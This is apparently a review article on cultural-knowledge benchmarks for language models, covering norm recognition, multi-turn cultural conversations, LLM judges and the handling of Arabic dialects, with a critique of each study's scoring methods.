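A model that guesses at random passes the two-way check a quarter of the time. If a model knows 60% of the norms and guesses on the rest, it will pass on 70%, and one in seven of those passes will be luck. When the model fails a question that depends on a norm it passed by luck, the analysis counts a lack of knowledge as a failure to use knowledge.

The grouping adds to this problem. Each wrong option breaks a single norm, so a model that doesn't know that norm may well accept the option. Yet the question still counts as "with knowledge" if the model knows the other two norms. Accuracy on questions where the model knows all three would better measure whether it uses its knowledge.

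Models also succeeded on questions whose norms they had apparently failed to recognise. In one scenario, a man at a café in Kyiv suggests greeting everyone in a particular order and then introduces himself to a woman he has already met. Ukrainians have no set order for greetings. DeepSeek V3.2 correctly judged his behaviour inappropriate, but it reasoned that such formality is awkward in a relaxed group, which would be true in many countries. In another scenario, the analysis had placed a question in the "without knowledge" group even though the model knew that a Philippine passport application must include the mother's maiden name, so the check can understate what models know as well as overstate it.

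Some of the difficulty may have nothing to do with culture, because GPT-4.1 wrote the scenarios and then added irrelevant details to make them harder. Three human reviewers compared the options with the norms, and all three agreed on 98.1% of the option-norm pairs. But their instructions were to judge only by the norm as written, not by their own general knowledge. Their agreement confirms that the options match the text of the Cultural Atlas, but not that local people would judge them the same way. For example, a Ukrainian might find the suggestion about greeting order odd but not wrong.

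The experiment still gives good reason to think that leading models fail on many questions even though they can recognise the relevant norms. It is less certain how many of those failures come from not using cultural knowledge rather than lacking it.

### Recognising a name and producing it

Judging whether a stated norm is true is also easier than recalling the norm unprompted. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) measured how much easier recognition can be than recall by testing 18 open models on the same facts in both formats. The models had to name the figures who fill 27 roles, such as "the supreme sky god", in ten mythological traditions. They averaged 67% when picking the name from ten options and 26% when producing it themselves. Gemma 4 31B, the best at producing names, fell from 95% to 43%.

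Chelombitko and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to read a model's internal activity while it processed a name and a description of the role. The classifier identified the right tradition 79% of the time on average. They infer that the models hold the knowledge but lose it when generating an answer, but the evidence doesn't fully support this. A classifier that saw only the spelling of the names reached 60%, and recognising that a name is Finnish is much easier than recalling it. When a model got a name wrong in all five wordings of a question, its wrong answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time, which looks more like guessing than like one familiar name displacing another. The strict answer key may also lower the scores for generating names. For the Norse sky god it lists Thor, though that tradition's chief sky god is Odin.

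Without a local cue, a model has to fall back on some default. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that a classifier could often use the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model, to identify which of 22 countries a statement was about. But when a prompt named no culture, 60% of the model's answers were closest to those for the United States or Britain. That is a default rather than a failure to use cultural knowledge, because the prompts didn't call for any other culture.

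### Scenarios that need several steps

In CultureForest, the scenario usually names the country. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, April 2026) leaves more for the model to infer. It has 2,610 questions in 14 languages about 51 regions, and most contributors wrote in their native language. One question, in Chinese, is about choosing flowers in late August. To answer it, the model has to work out which festival falls at that time, recall its customs and what different flowers symbolise, and combine these facts.

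Lin and colleagues tested eight models that ranked highly on a public leaderboard in August 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search did best, at 44.5%. Without search it scored 37.9%, about the same as GPT-5 (37.6%) and Claude Opus 4 (36.7%). The gain from search suggests that missing or outdated facts caused some of Gemini's errors. Qwen3-235B, the best open model, scored 23.7% without search and 22.5% with it. Lin and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models haven't had enough training in using what they find. If so, when these models can search, they fail because they use the results poorly, not because they can't recall the facts.

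The errors that remained after search can't all count as failures to use knowledge, because the search may not have found the right page. Many questions are also hard by design. If at least two of three 2024 models could answer a draft question, Lin and colleagues asked annotators to make it harder if possible, for example by replacing a well-known place with an obscure one or by merging two questions, such as those about the entry rules for Hong Kong and for Bangkok. The team also removed every question that all 15 tested combinations of model and settings answered correctly. A score of 44.5% on the remaining questions is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do on typical requests, and it isn't comparable with a score of 90% on an unfiltered quiz. Visa rules are also more a matter of regulation than custom, and they are the kind of fact for which search is useful.

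Models scored much higher on *Macaron* (2026), a benchmark designed to separate language, cultural content and type of reasoning, which multilingual tests often mix. Native annotators filled in 100 templates covering seven types of reasoning with local content for 20 countries, in both English and a local language. *Macaron* reports that models with extended reasoning scored 80.8% overall and did almost equally well in English and the local languages. Guessing and elimination helped, because the questions are multiple choice or true-or-false. Even so, the result suggests that the combination of culture and reasoning doesn't fully explain CulturALL's low scores. CulturALL's filtering for difficulty probably matters too.

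### Noticing which part of a sentence is cultural

To use a norm, a model first has to notice that something depends on culture. *XCR-Bench* (Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tests this step directly. It places 1,098 items specific to American or British culture in everyday sentences, such as one about a woman who never takes off her wedding ring. In the identification task, the model picks out "wedding ring" as the culture-specific part. In the prediction task, the model fills in the missing phrase. In the adaptation task, the model rewrites the sentence for Chinese, Arabic or Bengali readers.

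XCR-Bench tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, but it doesn't establish whether prediction or identification is harder, because neither of its scoring methods compares the two tasks fairly. The paper reports that the models were much better at prediction, which would fit the idea that models know cultural facts but don't notice when they matter. GPT-4o, for example, scored 78.5% on prediction and 57.7% on identification. These are lenient scores, which give partial credit for similar meaning in prediction but for similar spelling in identification. Under strict scoring, which requires an exact match, all eight models did better on identification, and GPT-4o scored 43.7% on prediction and 50.9% on identification. The strict scores aren't a fair comparison either, since several phrases can fit a gap equally well.

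Kabir and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence that identification needs reasoning. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning scored 52.3% on the strict measure, compared with 59.1% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. But on the lenient measure they scored almost the same, 59.9% and 60.0%.

The adaptation task shows how a model can favour one group of a language's speakers. When adapting Christmas or Halloween for Bengali readers, models often chose Puja, a Hindu festival, over Eid, although most Bengali speakers are Muslim. Few models could lack knowledge of Eid, so this looks like a poor choice rather than a gap in knowledge. The effect on scores was small. The largest significant difference between the versions for West Bengal and Bangladesh was three points out of 100.

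### Reasoning in the culture's own language

If a model has knowledge that it doesn't use, the language it reasons in might affect what it recalls. In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained open models to reason either in English or in a language associated with the culture in question, whichever worked better. First, each model translated its own reasoning on 200 questions into 30 languages and learned from these translations to reason in a specified language. It then answered each cultural question twice, reasoning once in English and once in the associated language. An LLM judge compared the answers, and the team trained the model on the better ones. All the training text came from the models themselves, so the team attributes the improvements to the choice of language rather than to new knowledge.

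After training, CulturalBench scores rose from 70.9% to 72.7% for Qwen3-4B, from 78.2% to 81.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 81.3% to 82.0% for Qwen3-32B. Ye and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini find the cultural claims in each model's reasoning that supported the correct answer, and check whether they were true. The share of true claims rose from 48% to 53% for Qwen3-4B and from 49% to 55% for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-4B's reasoning contained fewer such claims after training, 2.7 per question instead of 3.4. True claims fell from roughly 1.6 to 1.4 per question and false ones from 1.8 to 1.2, so the share of true claims rose mainly because there were fewer false ones.

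Language may not have caused all of this improvement. The judge compared answers with the cultural facts that came with each question, so the training rewarded correct answers as well as a choice of language. Qwen3-32B also improved more when it answered without reasoning (1.7 points) than with it (0.7 points), and a better choice of reasoning language can't explain the gain without reasoning.

The language of the question also matters, but using the local language doesn't always help. When Lin and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro English translations of their questions, its score fell from 44.5% to 36.4%, perhaps because the translations lost local wording that had served as a cue. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares newer models with survey data from 16 societies. With English prompts, the models' answers varied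 too little between societies. Prompts in the local language removed 22% of this shortfall for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 23% for GPT-5, 53% for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the models' cross-cultural correlations with the survey were only 0.27 to 0.43, so many of the differences they produced did not match those in the survey. In the NormAd experiment, changing the language changed 9% to 14% of the judgments, about as many from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

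## What happens in a conversation of several turns?

In a conversation, people add details as they go and rarely point out which ones matter culturally, whereas a quiz question contains everything a model needs to answer it. In one Indonesian dialogue from *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a young Chinese Indonesian woman wants a cheap birthday present for her grandmother that won't seem unlucky. The assistant suggests a framed family photograph, jasmine tea or homemade jam, and warns against clocks and sharp objects. In her third message the woman mentions that her grandmother has mild diabetes, and the assistant switches to low-sugar jams.

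The assistant had to recall the belief about clocks although nobody had mentioned it, and then change its advice when a new fact came up. Even correct advice can have the wrong tone if it is too blunt or too familiar for the person who receives it.

Models also have trouble with long conversations that don't involve culture. Tan and colleagues cite studies, including one by Laban and colleagues (2025), which found that assistants can lose track of the context or settle on an assumption too early. A poor score in a cultural dialogue may therefore reflect this general weakness.

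### Who sees what in CultureConverse

CultureConverse covers 58 identity groups in ten East and Southeast Asian countries, such as Tamil Hindus in Singapore and Ilocano Catholics in the Philippines. A simulated user from one of these groups asks an assistant for help with an everyday matter such as food, money or health. Before the conversation starts, GPT-5 mini writes a scenario, drawing on Wikipedia passages and a list of 962 taboos. The scenario, which the assistant doesn't see, includes criteria for success, taboos to respect and harmful advice to avoid.

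| | Conversation so far | User's background | User's current goal | Taboos and success criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Yes | No | No | No |
| Simulated user | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tan and colleagues describe the roles this way in their overview, but elsewhere they say the simulated user can also see the taboos.

Each scenario has three to five planned phases. A phase gives the simulated user a goal, some cues to mention and conditions for moving on. In one scenario, the user is a young woman in Singapore who is cooking dinner for a client from Kelantan, a mostly Muslim state in Malaysia. In the first phase, she asks what to cook and mentions Kelantan, the client's use of the Malay title "Encik" and his taste for village-style food. In a good reply, the assistant infers that he may avoid pork and alcohol, and allows for evening prayers when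 suggesting a time to eat. In the second phase, she asks how to check what he can eat without asking bluntly whether he is Muslim. She stays in a phase until the assistant's reply is good enough or the conversation reaches a limit.

In the recorded conversation, the first message contained all three cues, and the assistant immediately told her to assume that the client was Muslim. Most later messages were about practical details, such as a cooking plan and how to serve dinner on a coffee table. A single question could have tested the main cultural inference just as well.

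The simulated users may also be less open than real ones. Under the instructions for writing their first messages, "I'm Muslim and need restaurant advice" is too explicit. This makes the test harder, but many people would tell an assistant that, so a low score could overstate how often the assistant would fail someone who states their needs.

### A wedding at a hotel

In another episode, a Malaysian Chinese father is about to meet a hotel's banquet manager about his child's wedding. He wants a quiet space for the morning tea ceremony and asks what he should get in writing. The hidden taboos include burning incense indoors at a hotel banquet and holding major wedding rites in the seventh lunar month. To succeed, the assistant should advise him to get a written clause listing the permitted ritual practices. It fails if it overlooks the conflict between the ritual and the hotel's safety rules.

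The assistant begins with a checklist. The father then says he will bring "ritual items" and asks for a contract clause that permits them. That phrase is a local cue that the items could well include incense, but the assistant only drafts the clause. In his third message, the father writes "actually you missed fire safety for incense" and asks how to raise the subject with the manager and the elders. The assistant then gives safety advice, and later recommends going to the hotel's general manager before walking out.

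The judge gave this conversation 5 out of 5 for helpfulness and 4 each for honesty and harmlessness. But the simulated user had pointed out the problem the assistant was supposed to notice. The high score shows that the assistant responded well to a correction, which is useful in practice, but is weak evidence that it can spot such a problem unaided. Much of the task was also ordinary negotiation, such as agreeing on exact times and avoiding verbal promises.

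### How 18 models scored

Tan and colleagues ran 14,610 conversations with each of 18 models, half in English and half in a local language. The judge scored helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 1 to 5, and the assistance score is the average of the three. The judge also marked a conversation as free of violations if the assistant broke none of the hidden taboos or safety rules. Most of the models are smaller, cheaper ones, so the results don't show what the strongest current systems can do. The table gives results for nine of the 18 models.

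| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Assistance score | Free of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.80 | 4.60 | 4.45 | 4.28 | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.58 | 4.28 | 4.47 | 4.11 | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.39 | 4.32 | 4.33 | 4.01 | 89.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 3.69 | 3.54 | 4.24 | 3.82 | 85.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.38 | 3.94 | 4.08 | 3.80 | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.45 | 3.72 | 4.05 | 3.74 | 81.6% |
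| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.21 | 3.50 | 3.83 | 3.51 | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.77 | 3.75 | 3.66 | 3.40 | 80.1% |
| Mistral Small | 3.23 | 3.09 | 3.45 | 3.25 | 68.4% |

Honesty accounts for about three quarters of GPT-5 mini's lead over Qwen 3.6. The judge scores honesty without using the taboos or the success criteria, and mainly penalises false or overconfident claims. The ranking therefore depends heavily on a quality that isn't specific to culture. The share of conversations without violations is a more direct measure of cultural competence, although violations also include general misconduct such as recommending bribery.

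Half of the scenarios add social friction, either by placing the user in an unfamiliar setting or by including a taboo or safety trap. Assistance scores were only 0.04 to 0.08 points lower in these scenarios, while the best and worst models were more than a point apart. The scenario writer had to include at least one taboo in every scenario, even the ordinary ones, so this comparison is between more and less friction and doesn't show that cultural difficulty hardly matters.

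In a more informative experiment, GPT-5 mini received the hidden guidance and repeated the test scenarios. Its assistance score rose by 0.13 points, and the share of conversations without violations rose by 5.5 percentage points, from 87.7% to about 93%. More than half of the violations remained even though the assistant had the list of taboos. Some of these may be judging errors, but missing information can't explain the rest. The improvement may not come entirely from the list of taboos, since the guidance also included instructions to ask questions and avoid inventing facts.

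Scores also varied by language and identity group. Gemini models scored 0.10 to 0.25 points higher in local languages than in English, while DeepSeek V3.1 scored lower. GPT-5 mini's scores differed by up to 0.165 points between identity groups and were lower for groups such as Tamil Hindus and Indian Muslims.

Tan and colleagues also trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 27,860 conversations that had received full marks. Llama 3.1 8B's assistance score rose from 3.03 to 3.10 in English and from 2.46 to 2.55 in local languages. SEA-LION v4 8B, a model for Southeast Asia, gained 0.05 points in English and 0.03 in local languages. These tests used 500 conversations per language and, judging by the published margins of error for the full test, chance alone could shift an average over that many conversations by roughly 0.05 points. On seven multiple-choice tests, average accuracy rose by 0.88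 percentage points for Llama and 0.52 for SEA-LION. Tan and colleagues call the gains modest and a proof of feasibility.

### One model in three roles

GPT-5 mini simulates the user, judges the conversations and ranks first. A model that judges its own answers may score its own style higher, and may miss its factual errors because it relies on the same false information when judging. The three GPT-5 models have the highest honesty scores, which is consistent with these biases. But GPT-OSS 120B, another OpenAI model, has one of the lowest, at 3.36, so the judge doesn't simply favour OpenAI's models.

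Tan and colleagues checked GPT-5 mini's scores against human judgment. They recruited 42 annotators from the regions concerned to score 1,250 conversations, with three annotators per conversation. GPT-5 mini came within one point of the average human score 90.1% of the time, while two annotators came within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The average gap was 0.58 points between GPT-5 mini and the human average, and 0.73 points between two annotators.

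GPT-5 mini had an easier comparison because it was measured against the average of three people's scores, which is steadier than one person's. If annotators' errors are independent and similar in size, a fourth annotator would be about 0.59 points from the average of the three. GPT-5 mini therefore did about as well as a fourth annotator would have. Tan and colleagues also tried ten other models as judges, and none agreed with the annotators as closely.

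However, all 1,250 conversations came from runs in which the assistant was GPT-5 mini with the hidden guidance. Because no other assistants took part, the check can't show whether the judge favours GPT-5 mini. The guidance also made serious mistakes rarer, so the annotators had fewer chances to see whether the judge catches them. Rescoring all 18 models with a judge from another company would test favouritism more directly.

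Agreement within one point is also easy to reach when most scores are high. In the main test, 91% of GPT-5 mini's harmlessness scores were 3, 4 or 5, so a judge that always answered 4 would have matched GPT-5 mini to within one point 91% of the time. Across all the measures, GPT-5 mini was slightly stricter than the annotators, which Tan and colleagues take as reassurance that its scores are not inflated. But it was 0.17 points more lenient than the annotators on harmlessness, the score that depends most on taboos.

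The judge can also apply a taboo too rigidly. In one conversation, a Christian user in Malaysian Borneo wants an inexpensive way to return the favour after a neighbour brought tuak, a rice wine, to dinner. The assistant suggests a jar of tuak. The judge gave this 1 out of 5 for harmlessness because alcohol could offend Muslims in a mixed village, even though the neighbour had brought tuak to the dinner. Checking before giving alcohol is still sensible.

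### Noticing a problem before and after a hint

*SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) scores noticing a norm separately from knowing it, using 3,060 handwritten scenarios about 60 countries. One model plays a character who proposes something unsuitable, and the tested model responds as a second character. In one scenario, two students are choosing a present for a Japanese friend, and the first suggests lilies, which people in Japan associate with funerals. If the tested model objects without a hint, it gets credit for awareness. If it doesn't, the first student hints that something may be wrong, and the model can still get credit for knowledge by stating the relevant fact.

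GPT-4o, playing a Japanese student, called the lilies a great idea and suggested adding a card. When the other student asked whether lilies were a good choice for someone from Japan, it replied that they can be associated with funerals and suggested cherry blossoms. It mentioned the association only when asked directly, which is a clear example of the knowledge-application gap.

Later in each conversation, the first character brings up a matter of values, such as whether colleagues should give up their leisure time to finish a project. The model gets credit for stating the value most people in the country hold. It also gets a separate behaviour score from 0 to 3, with 3 for achieving its own goal while respecting that value. Wu and colleagues tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2025, five of which appear below.

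| Model | Noticed the problem unprompted | Stated the fact | Stated the value | Full marks for behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 58.1% | 44.7% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.3% | 52.8% | 41.5% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o | 44.8% | 60.7% | 31.3% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 49.8% | 36.6% | 49.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 30.4% | 20.2% | 24.0% | 42.8% |

GPT-4o stated the fact in 60.7% of scenarios but noticed the problem unprompted in only 44.8%, so in at least 16% of all scenarios it had the knowledge but didn't use it without a hint. Nine of the 14 models stated the fact more often than they noticed the problem. The other five, including GPT-4.1, noticed the problem more often, which can happen when a model is cautious for the wrong reason. Wu and colleagues describe a model that avoided giving chrysanthemums to a Dutch friend because of what the flowers mean in China.

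GPT-4.1 missed the problem in 31% of scenarios and may have known the relevant fact in many of them, so its result doesn't rule out a gap in individual conversations.

The role-play also makes the awareness score harder to interpret. In another scenario, GPT-4o played a Czech programmer and accepted purple orchids as a gift for a Brazilian friend, although Brazilians associate them with mourning. A real Czech programmer might not know that either, so a model could fail by playing its character faithfully. That explanation wouldn't apply to a model acting as an assistant. The lily example is stronger evidence because a Japanese student would probably know the custom.

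The behaviour scores give little support for Wu and colleagues' conclusion that there is a significant gap between what models know and what they can apply in conversation. These scores concern the value in the second part of the conversation, so they should be compared with the models' knowledge of that value. All 14 models earned full marks for behaviour more often than they stated the value. This may be because stating a value explicitly is a stricter requirement than respecting it.

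The lower behaviour scores are also hard to interpret, because the article and the judge's instructions define them differently. GPT-4.1 received a score of 1 in 42% of conversations. The article defines this score as reaching the goal but ignoring the other person's values, while the judge's instructions define it as respecting those values but not fully reaching the goal. If the judge followed its instructions, GPT-4.1 lost most of its marks for unfinished tasks.

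Some of the listed values, such as not wanting gay people or people with AIDS as neighbours, are also poor standards of conduct. If a model can correctly report that most people in a country hold such a view but doesn't go along with it, that shouldn't count as a failure of cultural competence.

SocialCC used GPT-4o as the judge, and GPT-4o was also one of the tested models. On 450 conversations that two people had scored, it matched their decisions 88% of the time on awareness and facts, 92% on values and 84% on behaviour.

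### Choosing the right tone

The way someone phrases a reply can matter as much as its content. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) combines six situations, such as giving criticism or accepting food, with eight relationships, such as boss and employee or husband and wife. Each of the 48 combinations has an opening line and five replies with much the same content in different styles. In one, a friend asks what changed after a failed exam. The other person can reply proudly, boasting of a superior study routine, or humbly, saying that the failure was a reminder to work harder.

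Three people from each of eight countries chose the replies they found most suitable, and the models then chose a reply for each country. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, each averaging about 59% accuracy. Across the five models tested, accuracy was highest for the United States and the Netherlands (both 64%) and lowest for India (49%) and Japan (52%).

The country averages are difficult to compare because the number of acceptable replies varies. Havaldar and colleagues accept a range of replies around the annotators' average choice, and the range is wider when the annotators disagree. If all three annotators pick the same reply, only that one is correct, and a random guess succeeds 20% of the time. If they pick the second, third and fourth replies on the scale, all three count, and a random guess succeeds 60% of the time. Without a correction for chance, a low score for India could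 mean that models understand Indian norms of style less well, or that the Indian annotators agreed more.

Each conversation also ends after one reply, which the model picks from a list. Culturally-Aware Conversations therefore measures whether a model can recognise a suitable tone, but not whether it would write in that tone or keep it up over several turns.

### Learning a norm from other people's reactions

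People often learn customs by getting them wrong and seeing how others react. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) tested in November 2026 whether six small open models could do something similar. Each model pursues a goal in a conversation with a local character, played by the larger Gemma 4 31B, who grants the model's request only if it follows an unstated norm. Gemma then scores the model 1 for following the norm, 0 for following it partly or −1 for breaking it.

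Without any memory of earlier conversations, the models' average scores ranged from −0.18 (Llama 3.2 3B) to 0.13 (Gemma 4 E4B). All of them scored highest in scenarios set in New Zealand and generally lowest in those set in China and Japan. Liu and colleagues then let each model use its score after a conversation as feedback, write down the norms it had inferred, and consult these notes in the next conversation. Every model improved, and Gemma 4 E4B reached 0.34.

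Part of this improvement comes from practice on the same scenario, since the notes always included those from an earlier attempt at it. On new scenarios, the notes raised Gemma 4 E4B's score by 0.12 points and Qwen3-8B's by 0.06, on a scale two points wide. In a small experiment with 15 scenarios, the team invented norms that no model could have memorised, such as showing special respect to children. Notes raised Gemma 4 E4B's score there from −0.42 to −0.03. A quiz can't measure this kind of learning because the model has no stored fact to recall.

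Liu and colleagues also report a gap between inferring a norm and acting on it. They say larger models behaved better than smaller ones from the same family, although both wrote down norms about equally similar to the real ones. Their scores support this for Gemma, but Qwen3-4B scored higher than Qwen3-8B both with and without notes. The similarity measure is also crude, since it compares the general meaning of two texts and can rate a norm and its opposite as similar.

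### Is there a drop from single questions to conversation?

None of these studies tests the same models on the same norms both in single questions and in conversation, so none shows that scores drop in conversation when the norms are the same. SocialCC comes closest because it tests the same fact before and after a hint, but both tests take place in one conversation. It shows that some models have knowledge they use only after a hint, but not that they would have done better on single questions.

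Tan and colleagues describe two other projects that extend the range of conversations, but going by their descriptions, neither has a user who seeks an assistant's help while hidden constraints gradually emerge. *LiveCultureBench* (2026) places agents in a simulated town with 1,000 character profiles, and checks both whether they complete their tasks and whether they follow local norms. Reporting the two results separately would avoid the confusion over SocialCC's behaviour scores. *SEADialogues* (2025) is a collection of 32,000 dialogues in eight languages between characters with assigned backgrounds.

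The scenarios in CultureConverse contain most of the material for a matched comparison. For the dinner in Singapore, a researcher could ask a model directly whether to serve pork to a Muslim guest from Kelantan. The researcher could then give the same model one message containing the host's request and all the cues, but no mention of religion. Finally, the researcher could spread the cues over several messages, one at a time. If the model answered the direct question correctly but failed with the single message, that would be a knowledge-application gap. If it failed only when the cues arrived separately, the conversation itself would have caused the problem.

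## What happens with dialects and knowledge specific to one region?

Many cultural tests treat a country as a single unit and use its standard language. But someone in Dubai may ask an assistant in Emirati Arabic about a cousin's wedding, and someone in northern Saudi Arabia may ask about a custom that people in Jeddah don't share. Matched comparisons are also easier to make for dialects than for conversations, because translators can put the same question into two varieties of a language without changing its cultural content.

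### One conversation in two kinds of Arabic

More than 400 million people speak Arabic. Newspapers and textbooks use Modern Standard Arabic, but people mostly talk to their families and friends in regional dialects, which differ from it in vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. Most Arabic cultural tests use the standard language for questions about subjects such as weddings, which friends would rarely discuss in it. This is reasonable for testing an assistant that drafts official letters, but less so for one that helps with everyday life.

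Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in MSA and Arabic Dialectal Dialogue*, built ArabCulture-Dialogue, a set of 3,471 short dialogues from 13 of the 22 Arab countries, each in both standard Arabic and the country's dialect. An OpenAI model drafted a dialogue from each question in an existing standard Arabic quiz. Then 26 native speakers, two per country, rewrote the drafts, translated them into their own dialects and checked each other's work. Each dialogue has three possible final replies, one of them culturally correct. In early versions the correct reply was sometimes noticeably longer than the others, so the native speakers made all three similar in length and tone.

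In one Emirati dialogue, Saeed has heard that Obeid did something at a wedding before the songs began. Obeid explains that it is a custom to honour and welcome guests, and Saeed asks what he was doing with the incense burner. The model has to choose whether Obeid was using oud, a scented wood, on the guests as perfume (the correct answer), as a disinfectant or as a traditional performance.

The two versions share their content but not their everyday words. For "many", the standard version has *kathir* and the Emirati one *wayid*. A model could rule out disinfection in either version without knowing the custom, since Obeid has just said that it honours guests. (The published example gives "performance" as the answer to the Emirati version, although the options are the same, so this is probably a misprint.)

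Besides choosing a reply, the models translated the dialogues between standard Arabic and dialect and wrote the next line of a dialogue in a specified variety of Arabic.

### Choosing a reply in dialect

Smaller models generally chose the right reply less often in dialect. The accuracy of SILMA-9B, a model built for Arabic, fell from 78.3% in standard Arabic to 71.6% in dialect, and that of the multilingual Gemma 2 9B fell from 67.1% to 60.9%. Random guessing among the three options would get 33%, so SILMA-9B's chance-corrected score fell from about 67% to 57%. Both versions had the same cultural content, so this loss comes from the language.

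The two strongest models did about equally well in standard Arabic and dialect. GPT-5 scored 94.3% and 94.8%, a difference of about 17 dialogues, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.2% and 93.9%. This fits Bhatti and Alam's multiple-choice results, in which GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 showed no consistent loss in dialect. *AI can spot the right answer at an Emirati wedding* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, where most of the team works, says that every model did worse in dialect, but GPT-5 did slightly better on this task.

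Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference to show, so a harder test might still reveal one. The dialogues may also be easier than real messages because the native speakers translated them from standard Arabic, and Al Kautsar and colleagues say some translations still show traces of it.

Nearly all the models scored lower on customs particular to one country than on customs shared across the Arab world. In dialect, GPT-5 scored 92.4% on country-specific dialogues and 96.4% on dialogues about shared customs, while SILMA-9B scored 66.3% and 75.1%. The two sets contain different questions, so the comparison isn't matched, but it suggests that local knowledge is a separate difficulty from dialect. Switching to dialect lowered Gemma 2 9B's scores by about six points on both sets, and lowered SILMA-9B's score less on the country-specific set. If dialect mainly kept models from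 using their local knowledge, the country-specific scores should have fallen more.

The average loss also hides large differences between regions. The appendix gives country-specific results for Hala-9B, one of the best small models:

| Region | Standard Arabic | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Levant | 78.1% | 71.4% |
| Nile (Egypt and Sudan) | 77.7% | 73.0% |
| North Africa | 75.5% | 66.3% |
| Gulf (including Yemen) | 71.2% | 68.2% |

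Al Kautsar and colleagues call North Africa the most challenging region, but for Hala-9B it was the hardest only in dialect. In standard Arabic, the model did better on North African customs than on Gulf customs, so it knew many of the North African customs but had trouble with the dialect. Most of its errors on Gulf customs remained in standard Arabic, which suggests that it lacked the knowledge. A developer would need different training data to fix each problem, and testing only in dialect wouldn't distinguish them.

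### The same exam in five dialects

Dialect also lowers scores on questions that have little to do with local culture. For *DIALECTALARABICMMLU*, Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025) had native or near-native speakers translate 3,135 questions from MMLU, an English-language exam, into the dialects of Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia, Syria and the United Arab Emirates. Nineteen open models with up to 13 billion parameters averaged 62.8% in English, 51.9% in standard Arabic and 47.7% in the dialects, with the lowest average, 45.0%, in Moroccan.

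Larger models don't necessarily lose fewer points when tested in dialect. Altakrori and colleagues later added Jais-2, an Arabic model family. Its 70-billion-parameter version scored about 12 points higher than its 8-billion-parameter version in both standard Arabic and dialect, but the gap between the two varieties was 3.5 points for the larger model and 3.7 for the smaller. GPT-5's steady result on the dialogues may therefore depend on more than its size, or on how easy the dialogues are. The exam study can't settle this because it tested no proprietary models.

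A model doesn't need to recognise a dialect to answer a question in it. The 19 models identified the variety of Arabic correctly in only 18.4% of the dialect questions, barely above the 16.7% expected from guessing among six. Knowing the dialect doesn't help solve an algebra question, and telling the models the dialect lowered their exam scores by about two points on average. In ArabCulture-Dialogue, by contrast, naming the country and region usually raised scores, probably because a country's name is a cue to its customs as well as its language. Hala-9B, for example, rose from 73.3% to 76.3% in dialect.

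### Understanding a dialect and writing it

A model can understand a dialect without being able to write in it. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) reports that almost all Arabic cultural benchmarks score models against an objective target, such as a correct answer or a safe response. Choosing the correct answer can show that a model understood the dialect, but not that it can write in it.

Whether a model needs to reply in dialect depends on the use. A user who asks in Emirati how to prepare for a wedding may be happy with advice in standard Arabic, but someone who wants a message to send to their grandmother needs it to sound like something they would say.

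In the writing task, the instructions named the dialect to use. GlotLID, a language-identification program, then labelled each reply, and a reply counted as correct only if its label matched the code assigned to the target country. The table compares these results with the multiple-choice scores. The last column shows how far the models' translations into dialect differed from standard Arabic, on a scale from 0 (standard) to 1 (strongly dialectal).

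| Model | Right reply, standard | Right reply, dialect | Wrote in exact dialect | Dialect level of translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 45.4% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2% | 93.9% | 50.5% | 0.67 |
| SILMA-9B | 78.3% | 71.6% | 7.8% | 0.39 |
| Hala-9B | 77.9% | 73.3% | 1.6% | 0.06 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1% | 60.9% | 16.4% | 0.53 |
| ALLaM-7B | 41.8% | 39.8% | 36.3% | 0.46 |
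| Native speakers | – | – | – | 0.61 |

The two strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, seem to understand dialects very well, but by GlotLID's classification they write the right one only about half the time. Much of that gap may come from errors in GlotLID. When the models had to reply in standard Arabic, GlotLID classified only 71.8% and 75.7% of their replies, respectively, as standard Arabic. Both models can write standard Arabic, and their translations into it were no more dialectal than the native speakers' versions, so most of the other replies were probably misclassified.

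GlotLID's errors are worse for some dialects. GPT-5 scored exactly 0% for the United Arab Emirates, Libya, Sudan and Yemen, as did every other model with published results by country, including three that the team had trained on the dialogues. This uniformity suggests that GlotLID's labels don't match the target dialects. In one Emirati dialogue about Eid, GPT-5 suggested visiting friends' homes after the morning prayer. GlotLID labelled the reply as Najdi, a dialect of central Saudi Arabia, and the team says it often does this even when a reply is unmistakably Gulf Arabic.

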